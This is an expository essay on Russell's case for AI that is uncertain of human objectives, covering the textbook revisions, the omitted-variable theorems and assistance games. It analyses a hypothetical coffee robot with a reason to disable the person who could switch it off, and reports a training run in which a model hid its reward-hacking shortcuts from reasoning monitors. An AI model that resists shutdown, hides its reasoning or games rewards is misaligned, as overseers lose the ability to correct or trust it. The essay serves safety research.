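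The University of California, Berkeley, launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in August 2016, with Russell as its head. His partners included the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, and computer scientists at Cornell and the University of Michigan. The grant-making organization Open Philanthropy provided most of the initial money, $5,555,550 over five years. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), an academic center could help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to start working on it.

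The older vocabulary remained in use after the argument changed. In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Conn (2016) described the center's subject as value alignment, in which machines learn what a person really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming. Russell said at the launch that it would probably be a disaster for robot designers to specify the values themselves, and that robots should learn by watching people and by reading. His 2014 plans also included learning from people, but by 2016 he had added a reason for the machine to behave well before it had finished learning.

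Russell took this argument to a general audience in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk filmed in April 2017. The talk's summary described his project as "robots with uncertainty" (Russell, 2017). "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", an essay from the same year, argued for reorienting the field and giving machines explicit uncertainty about people's true objectives.

By early 2019 Russell was applying uncertainty about objectives to ordinary software. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), a set of slides, uses image classification as an example. Engineers typically train a classifier as if every mistake were equally bad, but a system that labels a photo of a person "gorilla" can cause a scandal that costs the company millions. Russell proposed giving the classifier a prior over how bad different mistakes are. It could then label images when that was safe, answer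 "don't know" for others and ask people for more information.

Suppose the system assigns a 99 percent probability to a photo showing a gorilla and 1 percent to it showing a person. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the label "gorilla" has an expected loss of 0.01. If the system instead gives equal odds to a loss of 1 or 1,000 for mislabeling a person as a gorilla, the expected loss is 0.01 × 500.5, or about 5. "Don't know" is then the better answer as long as its loss is lower than that, even though the classifier's ability to recognize gorillas hasn't changed.

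In these slides, Russell also replaces "values" with "preferences" in the principles. "Preferences" fits the proposal better, because "values" can suggest that the machine needs a good moral code of its own. (In 2026 he said he regretted the term "value alignment".) He announces that the next edition of his textbook will treat the human objective as a hidden variable, whereas the previous three editions assumed that people give it to the machine.

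*Human Compatible* appeared in October 2019. In the extracts collected in *Book Notes*, Russell calls Wiener's article prescient but little known, and equates the "purpose put into the machine" with the objective that machines optimize in the standard model.

Russell also changed how he described uncertainty. In 2016 he had written that the machine *must* be uncertain, as a design requirement. In a New York Times article that accompanied the book, Russell (2019) wrote that machines with our objectives as their only guide will be "necessarily uncertain" about them, because the objectives are in us, all eight billion of us. This presents uncertainty as a fact about the machine's position rather than an added safety feature. But the location of the objectives does not guarantee uncertainty, since a programmer could build a machine that is meant to serve people and is completely confident in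 a wrong guess about what they want. The 2016 wording is safer because designers have to build the uncertainty in.

### How people received it

Some of the first readers to welcome Russell's critique had held similar views for years. When his Edge comment appeared in 2014, people who followed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, were struck that a respected professor was saying something so close to the institute's position. One of them thought MIRI deserved praise for having said it before it was respectable. Another pointed out that the third edition of Russell's textbook had already discussed the idea and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion to the 2015 agenda, also thanks MIRI for its technical agenda and Bostrom for his "seminal" book.

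The response within AI was less warm. Russell and colleagues reported in 2015 that people had called their agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", a description they rejected. Several years later, an NZ Herald article still described Russell as "something of an outlier" among AI researchers for raising such concerns.

Reviewers of the book often commented on who had written it. Scott Alexander, in *Book review*, called it "crystallized proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". *Superintelligence* had served that purpose earlier, but its author was a philosopher, and Alexander thought an AI expert was better suited to it. Such praise is good evidence that Russell made the worry more respectable, but much weaker evidence for his remedy, since a reader could doubt the remedy and still be glad that a leading computer scientist had raised the problem. Russell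 could also reach his colleagues more directly than through a popular book, by revising his textbook.

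## What changed in the 2020 edition of the standard AI textbook?

Russell and Norvig published the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in 1995, the third in 2009, and the fourth in April 2020, six months after *Human Compatible*. In the fourth edition they changed their account of what AI should aim at. They changed far less of the technical material, and they admit this in the first chapter.

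### The third edition's rational agents

Russell and Norvig begin *Introduction*, the first chapter of the third edition, by sorting eight of other people's definitions of AI according to whether they concern thought or behavior, and whether they judge success by human performance or by an ideal, rationality. This gives four approaches: thinking humanly, acting humanly, thinking rationally and acting rationally. A chess program that makes typical human mistakes might count as acting humanly, while one that always finds the best move acts rationally.

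The textbook takes acting rationally as its approach to AI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) remarks that even this authoritative textbook has no precise definition of AI, but its preface comes close to one. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis, adapts the preface to define AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from their environment and perform actions "to achieve a task", a phrase the thesis added.

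A rational agent does the "right thing", given what it knows. Russell and Norvig defined this precisely with a performance measure, a score for how the agent's surroundings turn out over time. The agent picks the action with the highest expected score, given what it has perceived and what it knew beforehand. It can be unsure about the world, but it takes the designer's score as given.

Russell and Norvig knew that designers can choose the score badly. Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns points for the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift. It can raise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. If the floor starts with 10 grams of dirt and each round takes half an hour, a robot that cleans once scores 10, while one that repeats the cycle for the whole shift scores 160.

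Russell and Norvig advised designers to score a cleaning robot on what they want in the room rather than on how they think it should behave. For example, the robot could earn a point for every clean square at each time step, so it would lose points for dumping dirt. Designers might also have to subtract points for noise and electricity use. Two robots can produce the same average cleanliness when one does a mediocre job all day and the other cleans energetically but takes long breaks. Russell and Norvig let the reader decide which is better.

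In this account it is the designer who has to notice the problem and write a better measure.

### A new aim in the opening pages

In the preface to the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig write that they used to define the goal of AI as building systems that maximize expected utility, with the designers supplying the objective. They no longer assume that the system knows the objective. It may have to learn what to maximize, and it has to behave sensibly in the meantime.

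Russell and Norvig give their reasons in the new edition's first chapter, *Introduction*. They write that the approach of building agents that do the right thing is so pervasive that "we might call it the standard model". In the next section, "Beneficial machines", they describe this model as useful so far but "probably not the right model in the long run", because it assumes that people will give the machine a complete objective. Russell took a stronger position in a 2019 magazine article, where he wrote that the model "must be replaced".

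Chess and route-finding come with an objective, but the designers of a self-driving car have to choose one. A car whose only objective was safety would stay in the garage, since another driver might hit it on any road. The designers therefore have to decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for the passenger's sake. In a laboratory they could reset the system after a mistake and try another objective, but they can't do that with a car already on the road.

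Russell and Norvig recommend Russell's alternative, a machine that pursues people's objectives but is uncertain what they are. Later in the chapter, they answer Wiener's warning much as Russell did in 2016, by advising people not to give the machine a definite purpose at all.

The third edition also mentioned existential risk, but according to a forum post on *Artificial Intelligence*, it mostly surveyed other writers' views. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig argue for the concern themselves in the introduction, a change the post treats as notable. Pearson, the publisher, lists deep learning, robots that interact with humans, and sections on privacy, fairness and "safe AI" among the new features of the Global Edition (Russell and Norvig, 2021), but does not list the changed assumption about objectives.

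### How much of the book changed

Russell and Norvig call it "perhaps unfortunate" that almost all AI research has used the standard model, because "almost all of the technical material in this edition reflects that intellectual framework". They then direct readers to four chapters with early results from the new approach. The contents pages of the Global Edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* give an idea of how much space these results take up:

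| Chapter | New material | Section it belongs to | Length of section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making Simple Decisions | When an uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off | Unknown Preferences | 4 pages |
| Multiagent Decision Making | Assistance games | Non-Cooperative Game Theory | 21 pages, mostly on other games |
| Reinforcement Learning | Learning what people prefer from their choices | Apprenticeship and Inverse Reinforcement Learning | 3 pages |
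| Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI | People whose preferences are inconsistent or hard to infer | The Ethics of AI | 19 pages, mostly on other issues |

The robotics chapter also has seven pages on "Humans and Robots". Anca Dragan, who worked with Russell on assistance games, is one of the book's contributing writers.

"Unknown Preferences", the section on inverse reinforcement learning and "Humans and Robots" add up to 14 pages, or 1.3 percent of the main text's approximately 1,055 pages. Adding every page of the two longer sections in the table, and the sections of the first chapter that discuss the standard model, brings the total to 61 pages, or just under 6 percent. That figure is too high, since most of those pages are about something else. Nine chapters on problem-solving, logic and planning take up 322 pages, and none of their section titles refers to human preferences.

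In the third edition, the chapter on simple decisions ended with a section on decision-theoretic expert systems. The 2020 edition replaced that section with "Unknown Preferences." The six sections before it kept their titles and still explain how to choose well once someone has supplied a utility function.

It might be fairer to compare these changes with what happened when AI researchers accepted uncertainty about the state of the world, which Russell often compares with uncertainty about objectives. The fourth edition has three chapters, or 115 pages, on how a machine can represent uncertainty about the world and update it as evidence comes in. But researchers had been developing those methods since the 1980s, while the paper that introduced assistance games was four years old in 2020, so Russell and Norvig did not have enough established results on unknown objectives to fill three chapters.

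In their introduction, Russell and Norvig also state one of the new results more strongly than Russell did later. They write that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. In 2022, Russell called this incentive only "nonnegative".

### Russell's plan to rebuild each area

In spring 2021 Russell was one of two instructors of CS 188, an AI course at Berkeley. In the final lecture, *The Future of AI*, he included a slide titled "Rebuild AI on a New Foundation". For each main area of AI, the slide names the part of the problem that designers normally supply and that a machine should no longer assume it knows perfectly.

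In search and planning, the fixed objective consists of a goal G(s), which determines whether a state s counts as success, and a cost c(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a. In reinforcement learning, it is a reward R(s, a, s′). In supervised learning, where a program learns from labeled examples, designers supply a loss for each kind of wrong answer. Robotics uses all of these.

The list also includes constraint satisfaction, in which a program has to find a solution that obeys a set of rules. A program that draws up a school timetable, for instance, might have a rule against mathematics on Friday afternoons. If no timetable obeys every rule, the program would need information about whether this one is a legal requirement or a teacher's preference that the teacher would trade for something else.

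In his 2022 essay, Russell put this rebuilding first among the new model's open problems. For each area, he asked how to describe the machine's initial uncertainty about human preferences and how information about those preferences should reach the machine while it is working.

The dinner robot's route planner is an example of what the work might involve. The main road takes 9 minutes and the park 10, so the ordinary planner returns the main road. Suppose the robot assigns a 30 percent probability to its owner disliking the main road as much as five extra minutes of travel. On average, the main road is then as bad as 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 10.5 minutes of travel, so the robot should go through the park. This doesn't require a new algorithm, because an engineer can enter 10.5 for the main road and run the old planner.

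Now suppose the robot can ask the owner before it leaves. If the owner doesn't mind the main road, the robot takes it at a cost of 9, and otherwise it goes through the park at a cost of 10. The expected cost is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 10 = 9.3, so asking is worthwhile if it has a cost equivalent to less than 0.7 minutes. The old planner can't find this plan, because it returns a single sequence of moves and the best route depends on the owner's answer.

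The textbook already covers methods for making plans that branch on what the machine observes. An engineer could treat the owner's dislike of the main road as another hidden fact about the world, much as Boutilier treated a user's utility function in 2002. Rebuilding search may therefore need less new theory than Russell suggests in his slide. But problems with hidden facts usually take much more computation to solve, and the engineer would still have to supply a prior and a model of how the owner's behavior reflects their preferences.

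### What readers took from it

Pearson says more than 1,500 universities use Russell and Norvig's textbook. AI4K12's *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a list of resources for teaching AI in schools, describes the third edition as the standard textbook for undergraduate courses. Neither source shows which chapters teachers assign, and a course on search and machine learning could easily skip the pages on unknown preferences.

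Even at Berkeley, Russell presented the new foundation in the last lecture of the course. He wrote on one of his closing slides that it "isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI", but teaching it last made it look more like an outlook on the future.

Later writers have used the textbook's definitions in different ways. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) describes the prevailing approach in AI as building agents that meet their objectives and are also "provably beneficial" to humans. Russell and Norvig presented provable benefit as something people ultimately want, not as a property of existing systems. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) is closer to their meaning. It cites their passage on the standard model in arguing that complex AI agents can't be perfectly specified, and gives the example of whether a self-driving car's objective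 includes fuel efficiency.

The older definition has also entered policy. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, has since 2019 defined an AI system in line with the textbook's 2009 edition, and legislators in many countries have drawn on that definition. The OECD's 2023 update allows for "implicit" objectives. This differs from Russell's change, since a system can pick up an objective that nobody wrote down and still pursue it as if it were certain.

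Russell and Norvig have not yet published a newer edition that could take the changes further. In June 2026, Pearson was still selling the fourth edition (Russell and Norvig, 2021), and it also labels the July 2024 Global Edition (Russell and Norvig, 2024) as the fourth.

In 2022 Russell called for a change in "the definition of AI itself". He and Norvig had already made that change in the opening chapter of the fourth edition. It is more than a reservation, because they supported it with a few results newer than the third edition. But it did not redefine the field's methods, and a student can still learn search, logic and planning from the book without reading about a machine that is unsure of its objective.

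## Why would a fixed objective that is nearly right cause harm?

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. He did want gold, but his wish left out his need to eat. Russell has used this story since 2014 to explain how a machine can give people exactly what they asked for and still ruin them. He argues that a machine optimizing an incomplete objective tends to sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out, and that a capable machine also has reasons to stop people from correcting it.

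### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Russell warned in 2014 that an optimizer pushes variables it controls to extreme values when its objective omits them. This matters when people care about one of those variables.

Suppose a machine has 10 units of some resource to divide between x and y. People value the result at √(xy), so they want some of each, but the designers told the machine to maximize x.

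| x | y | Machine's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The machine chooses (10, 0) because any unit it leaves in y could have gone to x. That split is worth nothing to people. If the machine starts at (2, 8) and moves one unit at a time, people benefit until it reaches the even split. After that they lose, and moving the last unit does the most damage. Designers who watched only the moves up to the even split would conclude that the objective was good.

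Some errors do much less harm. If the machine maximizes x^0.6 · y^0.4, it picks (6, 4), which is worth 4.9 to people instead of 5. But if it maximizes x + 0.99y, it goes back to (10, 0), since a unit of x always scores slightly more than a unit of y. That objective weights the two variables almost equally but leaves out people's preference for a balance. An objective's resemblance to the right one is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

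*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about omitted variables. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. The possible states s are those where C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so the attributes compete for limited resources. Each attribute i has a minimum, bᵢ. The designers give a robot a proxy utility function that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the robot gradually increases this proxy as far as it can.

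If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes. This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable.

In the main theorem, serious harm depends on whether, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u to people is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds and the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually bring people's utility down to or below any given level, however low. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can maximize while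 people's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

One way to meet the condition is through diminishing returns, where each further increase in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses. Many things people want plausibly work this way. The theorem applies whatever optimization algorithm the robot uses and however many attributes the designers left out, so an objective that covers 999 of 1,000 attributes can eventually fail as badly as one that covers a single attribute.

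However, the theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. It also assumes that the robot keeps optimizing, that it can move resources away from the omitted attributes, and that nobody changes the proxy. A GPS route planner stops once it has found a route, and it cannot use up anything else its owner values.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, the total first rises and can reach 20 when each attribute is at 5. But the system keeps raising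 revenue and engagement until they reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start. The loss is modest because, under this constraint, the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero.

Designers can also cause harm by rewarding a step on the way to what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can lead to severe misalignment. Suppose the dinner robot gets 100 for serving a meal, after which 1,000 steps pass before it can shop again. Its average reward is then about 0.1 per step. Now suppose the designers also give it 5 for every step it spends in the shop with a full basket, because a full basket usually leads to dinner. The robot then does best by staying in the shop forever, since it collects 5 at every step instead of an average of about 0.1.

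### Why a capable machine might resist correction

People could limit the damage by noticing the mistake and changing the objective, but Russell argues next that a machine with a fixed objective may have a reason to stop them. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange from 2019 in which he gave a new version of his coffee-robot example. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small probability that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button.

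If the coffee is worth 1 and the probability of shutdown is 1 percent, the robot's expected value is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. This gives it a reason to press the button even without a survival instinct or any hostility to people. More resources would also help a machine achieve its objective. If the machine with 10 units to divide acquires another 10, it can raise x from 10 to 20. People still get nothing, although an even split of the 20 units would have been worth 10 to them.

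The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people would rarely be the best plan in practice, because they would retaliate. If pressing the button creates a 5 percent chance that other people will stop the robot, its expected reward from pressing is only 0.95, and it should leave the person alone. But retaliation deters only a machine that people can still defeat. Russell replied that he had described the best plan for the problem as he defined it, and that the plan didn't depend on any built-in emotions. His example proves that a machine needs no special drive for power to act this way, but it doesn't show how often real machines would do so, which depends on their other options.

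Zador added that an all-powerful robot would not have to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. That is true of a task with a clear end, but not of an open-ended objective such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, which was another participant's example.

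### Do recommendation systems change their users?

Russell's best-known real-world example is social media. He wrote in his 2019 magazine article that recommendation algorithms learn to get more clicks "by manipulating human preferences", with disastrous results for democracy. In his account, a system that maximizes clicks does better if it changes users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

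Suppose a system shows one item a day to a user with varied tastes, who clicks half the time. The system could instead spend 30 days showing items that gradually narrow the user's tastes. The user would click only 30 percent of the time during those days, but 90 percent of the time afterward. A system that maximizes the chance of a click today would not do this. A system that maximizes clicks over a year would, provided it could learn that this works, because manipulating the user this way gets about 311 clicks, compared with about 183 otherwise.

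Russell's claim therefore depends on how far ahead the system optimizes. A system that optimizes only for the next click might still change people's tastes, but as a side effect rather than because the change raises its score.

The 2019 exchange supports part of the claim. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He offered these changes, along with limits on clickbait and a preference for posts that friends shared, as evidence that companies can correct a bad objective. Russell replied that this supported his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. Both conclusions are reasonable, since people did change the wrong objective, but only after the system had run on it at enormous scale.

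This episode doesn't show that the system made anyone more predictable. To test that, researchers would have to check whether a system had learned to change its users' tastes because the change brought it more clicks. A rise in clicks wouldn't show this, since the system might only have become better at finding what users already liked.

The episode better supports the weaker claim that clicks and time spent are poor stand-ins for what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly argue that the gap between engagement metrics and values such as truthfulness contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarization.

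Russell also compared omitted variables with externalities, the costs that a decision imposes on other people. Regulators can measure air pollution and tax it, so that companies include its cost in their calculations. Russell argued that this is much harder with manipulation, because nobody knows how to measure the damage to a person's preferences or beliefs. He suggested that machines should avoid interfering with parts of the world whose value is unclear, and that designers should generally avoid fixed-objective reinforcement learning in systems that deal with people.

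### A penalty on a model's written reasoning

Google published more direct evidence of an incomplete objective in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach to safety for a new language model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a training run that penalized signs of reward hacking in a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating.

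*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's figures, which come from a small training run that did not contribute to any model Google released. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

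If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 459. A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen less talk of cheating and might have thought the penalty was working.

The omitted-variables argument explains this well. The developers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty depended on what the model wrote. The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and writing less let it keep the higher scores it got from shortcuts. Google also examined a comparable run in which the training signal did not take the model's reasoning into account. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26 percent increase,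 since a model may learn more shortcuts during training even without such a penalty.

This concealment occurred in a small training run, and it can be explained without supposing that the model wanted to protect itself. The case supports Russell's first step much more than his second. But it also shows that training on an incomplete objective can make the resulting failure harder to notice, which matters for anyone who plans to correct objectives later.

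### Would anyone build such a machine?

Many critics accept that a badly designed machine could be dangerous but doubt that people would build one. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker argued that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that the safety culture of advanced societies would deal with any serious risk. LeCun said that machines will not have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in.

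Russell answers Pinker's point about instincts with the coffee robot, which protects itself only so it can fetch coffee. Pinker also cites safety culture as a reason not to discuss the risk. Russell finds this odd, because a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail and finding ways to prevent it. He also notes that advanced societies still had Chernobyl and Fukushima. These accidents show that safety cultures can fail, but not that AI's will.

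LeCun made a more practical version of the objection in the 2019 debate. He thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared it to building a car without brakes. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with our values. Russell replied that people do it all the time, and gave click-maximizing feeds as an example. Another participant, Richard Mallah, added that there are too many exceptions to list in an objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell a system before it is safe enough.

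A safeguard works only for problems its designers thought of. If the designers in the earlier example add a rule that y must be at least 2, the machine picks (8, 2), which is worth 4 to people instead of 0. This large improvement is a good reason to take LeCun's safeguards seriously. But the designers could write the rule only because they knew about y, and the argument is most worrying for things they forgot.

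The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that intelligence itself would solve the problem. He doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of a goal without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell answers that the program might understand this and still have no reason to change its plan. A self-driving car does not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. Similarly, a machine that maximizes x could know how much people value y and still choose (10, 0). This understanding becomes useful if the machine's objective refers to what people want, as Russell proposes.

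### Can people correct the objective as errors appear?

LeCun's strongest argument was that designers don't have to get the objective right the first time. People already correct children through education, and citizens and companies through laws. He expected machines to be easier to control than any of these, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so the people in charge could teach the machine to behave properly without rewriting its code.

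LeCun's view is closer to Russell's than the tone of the debate suggests. Both want the machine to keep receiving information about human preferences after its designers have finished. LeCun relies on people to notice an error and update the objective, while Russell wants the machine to treat its estimate of the objective as possibly wrong, so that it has a reason to seek and accept corrections.

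Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when regular corrections are enough. In their model, a person can replace the robot's proxy or switch the robot off at fixed intervals. Without further assumptions, the safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately, because it might destroy 100 units of an omitted attribute to gain 0.01 units of an attribute in the proxy. They therefore assumed that the robot wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from the omitted attributes goes into the proxy. A person can then guarantee an improvement by choosing as the proxy the attributes where a small gain currently adds the most utility for the resources it takes. The person has to update the proxy as that set of attributes changes.

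In the example with x and y, this means telling the machine to maximize x while x is smaller than y and stopping it at the even split, (5, 5). The person has to know that y matters and check often enough to catch the machine near that point. In the general model, the machine also must neither change the world faster than people can react nor interfere with their ability to change the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found another solution, in which the robot leaves every attribute the proxy omits unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain for people. Combining this with regular updates eventually leads to the best possible state. But it is hard to build a robot that leaves many things unchanged when nobody can list them.

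Developers also have to notice their errors in time. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes the AI company Anthropic for accidentally letting models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), influence their training more than once. While Anthropic was training its Mythos model, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did find and disclose it, which made correction possible, but only after it had gone unnoticed for a long time.

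LeCun suggested that if machines became too capable for people to set their objectives, people could use equally capable machines to do it. He compared these machines to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to judge another program's output. Yoshua Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a program trained against a fixed judge ends up producing a single kind of output. A machine that sets objectives can have the same kind of gap in its own objective as the machine it supervises.

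LeCun also proposed specialized machines to stop AI systems that went wrong, and likened them to police with authority only over AI. Russell called Zador's similar idea of protector robots "terrifying". Bengio understood Russell's worry to be that these robots would be armed and might themselves have the wrong objectives.

Bengio thought the disagreement was partly about how much risk people would accept. As an illustration, he said LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell did not, given what was at stake. Nobody in the exchange calculated a probability. LeCun has since kept to his position, arguing in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* that future systems with objectives and built-in guardrails will be safe by construction. He compares the task to making airplanes safe.

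Bengio has moved further from fixed objectives than Russell has. He told Fortune (2026) that systems optimizing for outcomes can develop hidden objectives, mislead users or resist being shut down. He proposes a "Scientist AI" that would give truthful, probabilistic answers and have no goals of its own. Russell's machine would still act on people's behalf, so it would need a way to choose actions while their preferences are still uncertain.

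## How does a machine act when it does not know its objective?

In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximize a reward function that only a human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The robot has to act while it is still learning what the human wants, and the game defines exactly what it means to act well in that situation.

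In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches someone's behavior, infers the reward function behind it and then pursues that function. For example, a robot that watched someone who wants coffee in the morning and adopted their reward function would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot always aims to increase the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what the reward is.

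### The rules of the game

The two players are a human, H, and a robot, R. The definition of the game has six parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions open to the human and the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the human does aᴴ and the robot does aᴿ.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ, and r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward that both players get at each step.
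- P₀(s, θ) is the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ.
- γ is the discount factor.

For the dinner robot, s might describe the kitchen and θ might record how much the owner likes chili. The game starts with a random draw of s and θ from P₀. The human sees θ, which stays the same, while the robot knows only the prior. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Both get the same reward, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. The robot's choices can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so it can't work out θ from its rewards.

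The reward function doesn't need a term for teaching or learning. The human benefits if the robot performs well according to θ, and the robot is more likely to do that if it knows θ. The human therefore has a reason to give up some reward now to inform the robot, and the robot has a reason to pay attention. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making the coffee under guidance, even if the first cups are bad. A separate bonus for asking questions could produce a robot that never stops asking, much as a bonus for a full shopping basket kept the dinner robot in the shop.

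### Paperclips and staples

A small game shows how much teaching can be worth. The human wants paperclips and staples, and values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose the human gives an expert demonstration, one that maximizes the immediate reward. If θ is above 0.5, the human makes two paperclips. The robot can then infer only that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Since it will learn nothing more, it can act on this average. Ninety paperclips have an expected value of 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, while 50 of each item are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 paperclips. It likewise answers two staples with 90 staples. An expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly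 0.5, and the robot answers that with 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of the human's output by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

For any θ, the human is choosing between three totals:

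- Two staples lead to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ).
- One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51.
- Two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ.

Choosing one of each is best for the human when 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which means θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. If the human plays this way, the robot has no reason to change its responses. After the robot sees one of each, its expected value of θ is still one half, so 50 of each is worth 50, while 90 of either kind is worth only 45 on average.

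*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls such a pair of strategies a pedagogic equilibrium because each is the best response to the other. The example proves a more general theorem that in some games, when a robot expects expert demonstrations, the human does better by not giving one. Designers of robots that learn from people should therefore expect experienced users to violate the assumption that they will demonstrate expert behavior.

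The expected totals show where the gains come from:

| How the game goes | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| The robot ignores the human and makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
| The human gives an expert demonstration | 69.00 |
| The human teaches | 69.27 |
| The robot knows θ exactly | 69.28 |

Most of the improvement comes simply from the robot attending to the human. Teaching adds only 0.27 on average because it changes what the human does in just 11 percent of cases, where it adds about 2.5. With teaching, the total comes within a hundredth of what the robot could achieve with perfect information.

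The same game shows when a robot should ask the human a question. Learning the exact value of θ before acting would be worth up to 17.8 to a robot that had seen no demonstration. It would be worth 0.28 after an expert demonstration and less than 0.001 after a teaching demonstration. So once the human has taught the robot well, even a small penalty for bothering the human is enough to stop it from asking.

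### Turning two players into one

Games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve because each player may have to track the other's beliefs, including the other's beliefs about them. The known methods for the general case take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

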